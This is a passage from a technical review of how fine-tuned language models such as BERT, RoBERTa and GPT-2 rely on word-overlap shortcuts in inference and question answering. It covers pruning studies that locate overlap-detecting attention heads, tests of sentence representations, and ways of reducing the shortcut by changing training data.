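The team found similar clusters among models trained to recognise duplicate questions, and followed those models during training. Some shortcut-using models near the boundary moved towards the better cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. Training a model for longer may not help if it already relies firmly on the shortcut. It may be possible to spot such runs early and stop them.

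An average can hide groups like these. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), some training runs learned to add long numbers and others failed, so the average described neither group well. Researchers should report the score of every run.

### Before and after fine-tuning

To find out whether the bias comes from pretraining, Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT before any task training. They put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and had BERT fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no", one for each label. They then fine-tuned it on small numbers of examples, and in a second version they balanced those examples across four levels of word overlap. The table shows accuracy in percent.

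| Training examples per label | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, counterexamples | Balanced training: HANS, entailed | Balanced training: HANS, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 | – | – |
| 16 | 45.6 | 73.2 | 34.4 | 95.6 | 9.3 |
| 32 | 46.9 | 98.3 | 3.3 | 82.2 | 21.5 |
| 64 | 49.6 | 99.4 | 1.1 | 69.8 | 35.1 |
| 128 | 52.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 95.7 | 7.7 |
| 256 | 56.4 | 98.1 | 3.3 | 84.9 | 17.5 |
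| 512 | 61.4 | 100 | 0.1 | 86.8 | 15.8 |

Without fine-tuning, BERT favoured neither answer on HANS. After fine-tuning on 32 examples per label, it labelled nearly every pair as entailed. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from fine-tuning. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, also found that the model used the overlap shortcut much less before fine-tuning than after. They reduced its use by keeping the model's weights close to their pretrained values, which supports the same conclusion.

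However, HANS has no low-overlap pairs, so the test before training can't show whether BERT would have accepted fewer of those. BERT also scored just 42% on MNLI at that point, so it could barely do the task.

After fine-tuning, the evidence for an overlap bias is clearer. With 512 examples per label, BERT's overall MNLI score implies that it labelled at least about 42% of the non-entailed pairs correctly, but it recognised only 0.1% of those in HANS. A general preference for "entailment" can't explain that result. With 32 examples per label, the MNLI minimum is only about 20%, so a general preference could explain more of the bias.

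Balancing the overlap reduced the heuristic gap from 100 points to 71 with 512 examples per label, but widened it with 16. The results varied a lot between runs. BERT's average accuracy on HANS stayed between 51% and 53% with balanced training, so balancing mostly changed how often BERT predicted "entailment" and did little to help it distinguish entailed pairs from counterexamples.

Some 2026 studies suggest that pretraining contributes to word-overlap shortcuts. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) that pretrained models often represent a sentence as closer to one that shares its words than to a paraphrase. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that BERT and GPT-2 represent the same word used with different meanings more similarly than different words with the same meaning.

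Both findings can be true, because Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT's answers, while these studies examined representations. A pretrained model may represent sentences with shared words as similar without linking that similarity to entailment. Fine-tuning can then create that link from a few examples, because shared words are easy to detect.

More pretraining might also weaken the preference for shortcuts. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested versions of RoBERTa on training examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a surface one. The model came to prefer the grammatical rule only after pretraining on a large amount of text.

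### An order for the checks

A researcher whose model fails on counterexamples can narrow down the cause in three steps:

1. **Repeat the fine-tuning with new random seeds.** A seed sets the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. This comes first because the later comparisons are hard to interpret without knowing how much the runs vary. If some runs do well, the researcher can keep one of those, after checking it on every kind of counterexample. If every run fails, the cause lies elsewhere.
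2. **Rebalance the overlap in the training data.** The researcher makes each label equally common at each level of overlap, keeps the total number of examples the same and trains several models. If they get more counterexamples right without rejecting more entailed pairs, the data were a large part of the problem. If they only answer "non-entailment" more often, they may need more counterexamples, or a model from which sentence structure is easier to extract.
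3. **Test the model before fine-tuning.** The test should include entailed and non-entailed pairs with both high and low overlap. If the model can do the task and already favours "entailment" when overlap is high, a different pretrained model may help. If the preference appears only after fine-tuning, it makes more sense to change the fine-tuning data or keep the weights closer to their pretrained values.

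## Locating overlap detection inside a model

Changing a model's training data can show why it relies on shared words, but not which parts of the model detect them. To find those parts, researchers can switch off pieces of a trained model and see which abilities it loses. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen did this with BERT's attention heads in *The Heuristic Core* (2024). They found that some of the heads that seem to detect repeated words are also needed to get counterexamples right.

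### Pruning a model

The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a feed-forward block that processes every position separately. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, froze its weights and searched for a smaller set of heads and blocks that would give nearly the same outputs. This method, called *structured pruning*, removes whole components instead of individual weights.

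To remove a component, they replaced its output with its average output over the training data. If *aᵢ* is the component's output for the current sentence pair and *āᵢ* is the average, the pruned model uses

$$z_i\,a_i + (1-z_i)\,\bar a_i$$

where *zᵢ* is 1 for a component that stays and 0 for one that goes. The average gives later layers a typical input, but it contains no information about the current pair.

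There are too many combinations of heads to try them all, so Bhaskar and colleagues let each *zᵢ* take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusted these values step by step, as in ordinary training. The loss measured how far the pruned model's label probabilities were from the full model's, with a penalty for missing a target such as removing 50% of the components. At the end, they set every *zᵢ* to 0 or 1. They ran the search with 12 random seeds for each of their main targets. The search never removed a feed-forward block, so the resulting versions differ only in which heads they keep.

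### Similar MNLI scores, different results on counterexamples

The full model scored 83.3% on MNLI and 86.7% on subject-object swaps, far above the 19% average on swaps in the 100 runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen. This BERT model trained for five passes through MNLI, and its accuracy on counterexamples rose only late in training.

With half of the components removed, all 12 versions stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI. But on HANS counterexamples whose hypothesis is a clause from a sentence with "if", their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One version got 41.4% of the subject-object swaps right but 18.0% of the "if" sentences, while another got 19.5% of the swaps and 50.2% of the "if" sentences. The full model got 33.0% of the "if" sentences, fewer than the second version, so pruning can also remove components that lead the model to a wrong answer.

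With 70% removed, the versions still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI, but almost all of them failed nearly every kind of counterexample. They rarely rejected a hypothesis when all its words came from the premise. A fixed preference for "entailment" can't explain this, because a model with 75% accuracy on MNLI must correctly label at least about 62% of the dataset's non-entailed pairs.

Pruning can therefore be used to estimate how much of a model's test score simple features can provide, which here was about 75 of 83 points. But pruning a model to reduce the compute it needs may also make it rely on shared words much more than the original did, with only a small drop in its ordinary test score. MNLI contains so few counterexamples that a head needed only for them has little effect on the model's outputs there, so a search that matches those outputs can discard it.

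### Nine heads in every version

Nine of BERT's 144 heads survived in all 24 versions, the 12 with half of the components removed and the 12 with 70% removed. If each of the 12 smallest versions had kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number common to all of them would have been

$$144 \times 0.3^{12} \approx 0.00008$$

Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the *heuristic core*. Four of them attend mainly from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other. For "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", such a head links "doctor" to "doctor" and "president" to "president", although the words have changed places. Other heads in the lower layers attend to the previous or next word. Those in the higher layers are harder to interpret but often attend to the marker that separates the sentences.

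Attention patterns can be misleading, because a head may attend to a word without passing on anything that affects the answer. Bhaskar and colleagues removed each head from the full model to measure its effect. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies, in percent. Each of the last four columns covers one kind of HANS counterexample.

| Head removed | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Phrase with a preposition | Clause with "if" | Clause after a verb |
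|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| These three core heads together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |

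Removing head 0 in layer 4 lowered accuracy on subject-object swaps by 41 points and on MNLI by only 0.4. Removing all three early heads in the table made the model get almost every swap wrong, though it still scored 80.4% on MNLI.

Some of the same heads also matter for recognizing duplicate questions. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a BERT model fine-tuned on Quora question pairs and found eight heads in every pruned version, five of which are also in the MNLI core. Removing head 0 in layer 4 again had the largest effect, lowering accuracy on the PAWS pairs with different meanings from 14.8% to 3.3%. Since both models started from the same pretrained BERT, the shared heads may have detected repeated words before any fine-tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test this, but it would fit Lovering and colleagues' idea that models rely on features that are already easy to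 extract.

### Two rival circuits or one built on the other

A model that handles some counterexamples might contain two separate circuits, one that compares words and one that analyses sentence structure, with training determining which controls the answer. Researchers have used this explanation for *grokking*, in which a small network memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, learns the general rule. Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether the explanation also fits BERT.

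The versions that do well on counterexamples and the versions that fail them all contain the same nine heads. If the circuits were separate, the two groups should have few heads in common. The heads that appeared most often in the half-size versions also tended to appear most often in the smallest ones, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

The explanation also predicts that the model will need fewer components once the better circuit takes over. To check this, Bhaskar and colleagues pruned copies of the model saved at different points in training, looking each time for the smallest version with accuracy within 3 points of the full model's. For MNLI, this version stayed about the same size throughout training, but for the counterexamples it grew sharply as the model improved. The nine core heads were already in every pruned version just before that improvement began.

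So BERT seems to have learned to match words before it developed heads that use the matches. This order makes sense for subject-object swaps, because a model has to connect the two mentions of the doctor to detect that the doctor gives the advice in one sentence and receives it in the other. A head that links repeated words provides this connection, and later heads could compare the roles.

The evidence for this last step is indirect, since Bhaskar and colleagues didn't trace which later heads use the output of the core heads. A core head might instead do two jobs itself, such as matching words and recording their order. Bhaskar and colleagues also point out that removing three heads together causes a larger loss than the sum of the separate losses, which would suggest that the heads work together. But the difference is small on subject-object swaps, where the joint loss was 83 points and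 the separate losses add up to 76. On the "if" sentences, the joint loss was smaller than the sum, at 13 points against 21.

### Why deleting the heads is no cure

Deleting the early core heads makes the model less accurate on counterexamples, although it should make the model more accurate if those heads only supported the shortcut. Accuracy falls because the model loses information that it needs to reject a false hypothesis. The model evidently still detects that the sentences have the same words, since it continues to accept the counterexamples. Other heads or the feed-forward blocks may provide the information about this overlap.

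Deleting one of the later heads, head 10 in layer 10, modestly improved accuracy on some items. Accuracy rose from 33.0% to 41.1% on the "if" sentences and from 33.4% to 38.7% on clauses after a verb, while MNLI accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Without scores on matching entailed pairs, it is unclear whether this is a real gain or just a shift towards predicting "non-entailment".

Ravuru and Srivastava tried to erase the shortcut information instead of the heads. They found the directions in BERT's representations that encoded the shortcuts they had verified, including word overlap and negation, and removed those directions. This lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points on MNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI. The result doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from losing overlap, because they erased several features at once.

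Deletion can work for other shortcuts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The model learned to use the names, and its accuracy was about 33 points lower when a test review contained the name linked to the opposite label than when it contained the original name. The effect came mostly from a few heads in the last layers, which attended to the name and pushed the output directly towards a label. Switching such heads off greatly reduced the effect and did little other harm. BERT's early overlap heads are different because many layers follow them, and because matching words is useful for comparing two sentences, while an actor's name doesn't help in judging whether a review is positive.

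### RoBERTa, GPT-2 and larger models

Bhaskar and colleagues found much the same in RoBERTa. Twelve versions of the model, each with half its components removed, scored 84.1% to 85.8% on MNLI but 46.0% to 87.0% on subject-object swaps. All twelve kept the same eleven heads. Removing any one of these heads did less damage than removing BERT's most important head, and the largest drop was from 93.2% to 73.9%, on the sentences with a preposition.

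The results for the smallest GPT-2 are mixed. The full model scored 47.4% on non-entailed HANS pairs with "if" sentences and below 30% on every other kind of non-entailed pair. On the "if" pairs, average accuracy rose from 26.9% with 40% of the components removed to 33.9% with 60% removed. Over the same range, accuracy on one kind of entailed pair fell from 98.1% to 85.3%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 also learned shortcuts for recognising contradictions. The more heavily pruned models answered "entailment" less often on both kinds of pair, so their higher score on the counterexamples isn't clear evidence of better understanding.

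All of these models have fewer than 130 million parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion or more may learn to handle counterexamples in a different way, and they tested none of that size. Research on larger models has so far looked at related questions:

- *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* examines sentence structure in models with up to 12 billion parameters. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", for example, a model has to work out that "who" is the object of "liked". A few heads in the early to middle layers do much of this work, and strengthening the parts involved made models better at judging whether sentences are grammatical. That task doesn't require comparing a premise with a hypothesis.
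- Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, studied three models, including Llama-3-8B. They changed a fact in each passage, for example by moving Seattle's Space Needle to New York, so that the answer "New York" had to come from the passage. Replacing the outputs of about ten heads with those for an unrelated passage and question lowered the average probability of such answers to below 5%. One of the heads attended sharply to the answer itself. The passages had no distractor sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the heads find an answer by matching the question's words.

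### Comparing a paraphrase with a sentence that shares more words

Rizwan and colleagues examined newer and larger models in June 2026, but they studied the models' representations of sentences instead of individual heads. Their test uses triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase of it and a distractor that shares most of its words but means something else. One triplet is:

- Sentence: "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
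- Paraphrase: "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
- Distractor: "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

A model turns each sentence into a list of numbers at every layer. Rizwan and colleagues took either the average over all the words or the numbers for the last word, scaled each list to length 1 and measured the distances between them. A triplet counts as a success if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. For layer *ℓ*, a set *T* of triplets and a distance *δ*, the success rate is

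$$SR_\ell = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(s,p,d)\in T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\delta_\ell(s,p) < \min\{\delta_\ell(s,d),\ \delta_\ell(p,d)\}\,\big]$$

where *s*, *p* and *d* are the sentence, paraphrase and distractor, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the three distances came in random order, the rate would be one third.

A representation that only counts how often each word occurs puts the sentence and the distractor at a distance of 0, because they contain exactly the same words, including three uses of "a". The paraphrase replaces some of those words with "the", "while" and "holding". Its word counts have a cosine similarity of 11/√(16 × 12) = 0.79 with the original's, which corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.79), or about 0.64. The representation fails on this triplet because it places the paraphrase farther from the sentence than the distractor. To succeed,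 a representation must reflect which object the child holds.

Rizwan and colleagues used two sources of triplets. The easier one, CounterFact, contains unfinished statements of fact, and the distractor usually names a different person or thing. For "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The harder one, SugarCrepe++, contains 4,752 image captions. Its distractors replace or swap objects or attributes, or change a relation, such as moving a parked motorcycle from inside a building to outside.

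The models were Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without training to follow instructions, and two embedding models trained specifically to place sentences with similar meanings close together. In Llama and Gemma, distractors caused errors at every depth. The success rate often dipped around the middle layers and improved in the later ones. Instruction training made little difference in the first half of the layers and helped more in the second, but failures on the captions remained common even near the final layer.

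The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact. On the captions, they did best when the distractor changed the main object and much worse when it changed only an attribute or a relation. Training for similarity of meaning therefore reduced the influence of shared words but did not remove it.

To test whether the errors peak where a model's representations keep the most information about individual words, Rizwan and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to recover the original word from its representation. Recovery was easiest in the early layers and hardest around the middle, where the distractors did the most harm. The middle layers' representations also did worse on several standard tests of meaning. These layers may therefore fail because distances between their representations reflect meaning poorly, not because they keep especially strong information about the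 words.

### What similarity shows about a model's answers

In some systems, similarity determines the result. A search engine may return the passage closest to the question, and BERTScore rates a summary by how similar its words' representations are to those of another text. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write texts that reused the words of news articles but contained no information about their content. BERTScore rated such a text at least as high as a genuine summary in 64% of cases.

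A model that judges inference normally reads both sentences together, so it can compare them in ways that the distance between two separate representations doesn't capture. Deng (2026) measured this difference in *Computation Over Geometry*, using pairs from PAWS-X, an extension of PAWS to other languages. In the English pairs, paraphrases and non-paraphrases had about the same word overlap. Deng used AUC, the probability that a random paraphrase pair scores higher than a random non-paraphrase pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

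| Model | Similarity of the two sentences, read separately | Classifier on the two separate representations | Classifier on the model's state after reading both | The model's own yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

When the models read the sentences separately, their representations were almost useless for recognising paraphrases. When they read both together, a simple classifier could usually tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases. Its score fell back to about 0.5 when the second sentence was replaced with an unrelated one, so it depended on how the two sentences were related.

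In Llama and Mistral, this information was clearest halfway through the network, where Rizwan and colleagues found separate sentence representations weakest. The models and tests differ, but the contrast means that a low success rate at a layer doesn't show that the model ignores meaning there.

The last column shows that a model may also fail to use information it has computed. Qwen's answers were about as good as the classifier's, while Llama's and Mistral's were only slightly better than guessing. From those answers alone, a researcher might conclude that Llama and Mistral can't distinguish a paraphrase from a rearrangement of the same words, although the classifier's results alone might lead the researcher to expect correct answers.

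Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge that their layer-by-layer tests don't establish what causes a model's behavior. Another of their experiments comes closer because it measured outputs. They made 2,000 edits to facts stored in Llama-3-8B, then asked about other subjects. The model's most likely next word changed for 56.6% of prompts that shared the wording of an edit and for 49.3% of prompts that asked for the same facts in different words. Shared wording seems to affect what the model produces, but the difference is only about 7 percentage points, and completing a fact is a different task from judging whether one sentence follows from another.

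## Reducing the shortcut by changing the training data

In most MNLI pairs where every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the premise entails the hypothesis, so training on MNLI rewards the overlap shortcut. Researchers can weaken the correlation between overlap and entailment by adding counterexamples or rebuilding the dataset. However, a model trained on added counterexamples may learn to handle only those kinds, or may pick up a new shortcut from them.

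### Adding counterexamples from templates

Templates are the easiest way to produce counterexamples. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs to MNLI, equal to about 8% of the original training set, using the same 30 templates as HANS. Half of the added pairs were entailed, which lowered the share of entailed pairs among those with full overlap from 89% to about 53%. BERT and ESIM then scored about 100% on every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90%. Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, still got only 26% of the lexical overlap counterexamples right.

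The effect on ordinary accuracy depended on the model. With the additions, BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%, and ESIM's also improved slightly. But SPINN's fell from 67.0% to 63.9%, and Decomposable Attention's fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

A model could reach 100% on HANS by memorising the templates. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, leaving out six of the 30 sentence patterns each time, and tested each model on the patterns it hadn't seen. The table shows some of BERT's results, in percent.

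| Pattern left out | Correct label | Trained on MNLI only | Trained with the other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| Opening adverb such as "probably" | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| Opening adverb such as "certainly" | Entailment | 100 | 96 |
| Clause after a word such as "unless" | Non-entailment | 50 | 100 |
| Clause after a word such as "because" | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
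| Passive premise, false hypothesis | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Passive premise, true hypothesis | Entailment | 100 | 0 |
| Average of all 15 non-entailed patterns | Non-entailment | 12 | 56 |
| Average of all 15 entailed patterns | Entailment | 97 | 73 |

BERT did well on the adverbs, where it had to treat "probably" and "certainly" differently even though the added examples contained neither pattern. On the examples with "unless" and "because", it rejected almost every hypothesis. On the passives, it accepted false hypotheses when the added examples contained only true ones, and rejected true hypotheses when they contained only false ones. It had apparently learned to give every passive premise the same label.

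Averaged over both labels, BERT's accuracy rose from 55% to 64% on unseen patterns, but to 100% on patterns it had trained on. Most of the improvement on unseen counterexamples therefore came from answering "non-entailment" more often. Anyone who adds template data should leave some patterns out of training in this way, including both entailed patterns and counterexamples.

The additions also helped BERT with comparisons, which do not appear in HANS. Dasgupta and colleagues (2018) had built pairs of comparisons, with a different vocabulary from HANS, in which, for example, the premise says that a cat is not nastier than a dog and the hypothesis says that the dog is not nastier than the cat. On pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT still accepted all the entailed pairs,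 so it was not simply rejecting pairs indiscriminately. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the short sentences benefited more because most HANS sentences are short.

Models can learn to pass a particular test from far fewer added examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, trained models on a small number of items from a challenge set and then retested them on that set. According to the summary in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), models trained this way largely solved the "and true is true" test by Naik and colleagues. On SQuAD questions with distractor sentences, the training raised the score but lowered accuracy on the original questions. Passing the "and true is true" test is little evidence that a model relies less on word overlap, since it can pass by learning to ignore the added phrase.

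### Swapping subjects and objects in natural sentences

Counterexamples made from real sentences have a more varied vocabulary and structure than those made from templates. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) used a program to swap the subject and object of sentences in MNLI. Its most successful method discarded the original premise and paired the hypothesis with its swapped version. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became a premise, and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" became the hypothesis it does not entail.

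They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each number. The two larger additions each outnumber the 261 full-overlap counterexamples already in MNLI. The table compares the average results, in percent, with those of the 100 BERT runs without added pairs.

| HANS items | No additions | 101 pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, counterexamples | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
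| Lexical overlap, entailed | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Subsequence, counterexamples | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Subsequence, entailed | 99 | 99 | 84 | 85 |
| Constituent, counterexamples | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Constituent, entailed | 99 | 98 | 97 | 97 |

BERT's MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. With 405 pairs, it got every subject-object swap in HANS right, and the benefit extended to other structures. With the largest set, for example, its accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on pairs like "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists", where the first sentence does not entail the second.

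Min and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT already represented the relevant grammar but hadn't learned from MNLI to use it for inference. If BERT had needed to learn each structure from scratch, a few hundred swaps shouldn't have helped with relative clauses. Training on examples with both sentences randomly shuffled and a random label didn't reliably help, so the model needed examples in which word order determined the answer.

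With the largest set, the method raised average accuracy over both labels from 62% to 75% for lexical overlap, but only from 52% to 54% for subsequence and from 56% to about 58% for constituent. The two smaller gains are expected, because a swapped sentence is not an unbroken stretch of the original and so gives no evidence against either narrower rule.

Every added pair had reversed nouns and the label "non-entailment", so BERT may have partly learned a new shortcut of rejecting a hypothesis whenever the nouns are reversed. This shortcut would cause errors on passive premises, where true hypotheses reverse the nouns and false ones keep their order. For example, "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". After the largest addition, BERT rejected 33% of the true hypotheses with passive premises and only 13% of the false ones, and it was worse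 than before at telling them apart.

Mixing in passive sentences with both labels seems to reduce this side effect. A set of 405 pairs that combined swaps and passives raised accuracy on lexical overlap counterexamples to 64%, less than the swaps alone did, but accuracy on the entailed pairs was still 92%. Min and colleagues call the swaps alone more effective because they compare the methods on counterexamples, but BERT's overall HANS accuracy was higher with the mixture (65%) than with the same number of swaps (63%).

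The program also mislabeled some examples because it treated every swap as non-entailed, although "The buyer met the seller" implies "The seller met the buyer". These errors didn't lower MNLI accuracy at this scale, but they could matter in a much larger set.

The training examples added through templates and swaps all have full or nearly full word overlap, so they contain no evidence against reverse overlap bias. Researchers who use them should also test the model on entailed pairs with low overlap.

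### Training on distractor sentences

In question answering, the natural counterpart is to train on passages with distractor sentences. Jia and Liang ran the automatic steps of AddSent on the SQuAD training set, without the crowdworkers' corrections, and trained BiDAF on the original and altered passages together. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, while its score on ordinary questions fell only slightly, from 75.8% to 75.1%.

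They then put the distractors at the start of the passage instead of the end and used a different list of fake answers. The retrained model scored 39.2% on this version, and the original model scored 34.3%. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid the usual fake answers, such as "Jeff Dean" when the correct answer was a person.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both cues. They placed each distractor at a random position and took its fake answer from another SQuAD question whose answer had the same type. Altered passages made up 20% of the training data. The table shows F1 in percent for a stronger version of BiDAF. Each question is scored with whichever of several distractors gives the lowest F1.

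| Training data | No distractor | At the end | At the start | Random position | At the start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Training with varied distractors kept the score at 76% or higher on every version of the test. The position of the distractors was a more important cue than the fake answers in them. A model trained with distractors only at the end scored 79.5% when they were at the end and 52.0% when they were at the start. Training with a fixed list of fake answers lowered the score by only about 3 points when the test used new ones.

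The model still lost several points to the distractors, and its score on ordinary questions fell by about one. Wang and Bansal suspected that it couldn't recognise opposites such as "domestic" and "foreign", so they marked each word in the question or passage that had a synonym or antonym in the other. This raised the score on AddSent to 78.9% and restored the ordinary score to 84.5%. Without distractors in training, the same marks raised the AddSent score by only about 2 points, presumably because the model rarely needed them to answer ordinary SQuAD questions.

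The distractors didn't cause most of the remaining errors. About 64% were on questions the model had already got wrong without one, and a third were answers taken from the distractor. However, all these tests build distractors from the question with much the same rules, so the model could have learned to recognise sentences of that style. A stricter check would use distractors that people wrote freely.

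### Generating questions with low overlap

Distractors break the link between shared words and the answer by adding misleading matches, whereas Shinoda and colleagues removed some of the matches between the question and the passage. They used a program to replace the shared words in each SQuAD training question, except function words, with random synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The program kept the new question if the overlap had fallen. For example, "What is heresy mainly at odds with?" became "What is heterodoxy mainly at odds with?"

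This produced about 70,000 questions, which they mixed with the originals to train BERT. The table shows exact match in percent before and after the additions, again split at an overlap of 0.3.

| Model and question set | Low overlap, before | Low overlap, after | Higher overlap, before | Higher overlap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, development | 72.3 | 73.5 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| BERT-base, test | 70.9 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 73.1 |
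| BERT-large, development | 78.7 | 81.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 |
| BERT-large, test | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 77.9 |

Scores on low-overlap questions rose in all four cases, but by less than 3 points. For BERT-large, the overall test score fell from 79.2% to 78.0%, because scores on other questions dropped and low-overlap questions are too rare to make up the difference.

The gains may not come from the lower overlap. Shinoda and colleagues also tested four neural question generators for comparison. One of them, InfoHCVAE, produced questions with more overlap than SQuAD's own, yet training on these raised BERT-base's exact match on the low-overlap test questions to 73.5%, almost the same as with the synonym method. However, training on them brought no improvement on the development questions, and the other generators often lowered the low-overlap scores.

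Even a real gain could come from better vocabulary rather than less reliance on shared words. After the synonym training, BERT answered the question about iPods correctly, and Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the model had learned synonyms. Testing it on distractor sentences would help separate the two explanations, because a model that had only learned more synonyms could still choose a distractor that shares words with the question.

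Replacing words automatically also introduces errors. For example, "How many documents remain classified?" became "How many text file remain classified?" A synonym that doesn't fit the context can change the question's meaning. If only the generated questions contain such odd wording, a model might learn to treat them differently from natural ones, so the low-overlap test set should consist of questions that people wrote.

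### Filtering and generating a whole dataset

Rebuilding a dataset takes more work but can address several shortcuts together. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write new inference pairs, then filtered them by how strongly simple features predicted the labels. The features included word overlap, hypothesis length and individual words. For a feature *x* that occurs in *n* pairs and a label *l*, they calculated

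$$z(x,l) = \frac{\hat p(l \mid x) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where *p̂(l | x)* is the share of those pairs with label *l*, and *p₀* is the share expected if the feature revealed nothing, or one third for three labels. For full overlap in MNLI, McCoy and colleagues' counts give a share of 0.89 among 2,419 pairs, so *z* is about 58. A feature unrelated to the label would usually score between −2 and 2.

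The filter builds the new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it finds the features with the highest scores for each label and rejects any pair that has both one of these features and the label that feature predicts. It might therefore reject a high-overlap pair labelled "entailment" but keep one labelled "contradiction".

Wu and colleagues first had to train GPT-2 to avoid the unwanted features, because the filter would otherwise have removed about 85% of the SNLI-style pairs it generated. They warn that adding the unfiltered pairs would have strengthened the shortcuts. When they filtered both MNLI and the generated pairs, BERT's HANS accuracy rose from 54.4% to 67.7%, averaged over five runs, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.6%. When they kept all of MNLI and added only the filtered pairs, HANS accuracy rose less, to 62.6%, but MNLI accuracy rose to 84.7%.

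The filter could in principle also weaken the link between low overlap and non-entailment, but HANS has no low-overlap pairs to test this. The filter is also designed to make the labels equally common for every feature, even though overlap and entailment are naturally linked.

Unfiltered generated data may do less harm than Wu and colleagues feared. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on MNLI and had it write 1.8 million pairs. Full overlap occurred in 3.9% of the entailed pairs it wrote, compared with 1.6% of those in MNLI. But full overlap was also more common among the non-entailed pairs, so the share of full-overlap pairs that were entailed rose only from about 90% to 92%.

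They used samples of these pairs to train Llama-2-7B classifiers that had already seen different amounts of MNLI. HANS accuracy didn't fall consistently, but in most settings more MNLI data helped more or hurt less than the generated data. Training on a deliberately biased sample, in which all the entailed pairs and no others had full overlap, drove accuracy on lexical overlap counterexamples towards zero. Researchers should therefore measure how strongly overlap predicts the label in generated data before using it, since the number of high-overlap pairs alone is a poor guide.

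### WANLI: generated pairs with human labels

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, combined generation with human review in four steps:

1. They trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and selected the quarter of the pairs on which its confidence in the correct label varied most during training. Earlier work suggested that such pairs include more counterexamples to simple cues.
2. They grouped each selected pair with four others that had the same label and that the model represented similarly. GPT-3 then wrote five new pairs in the same pattern.
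3. They kept the half of the new pairs on which the model's predictions had varied most between stages of its training.
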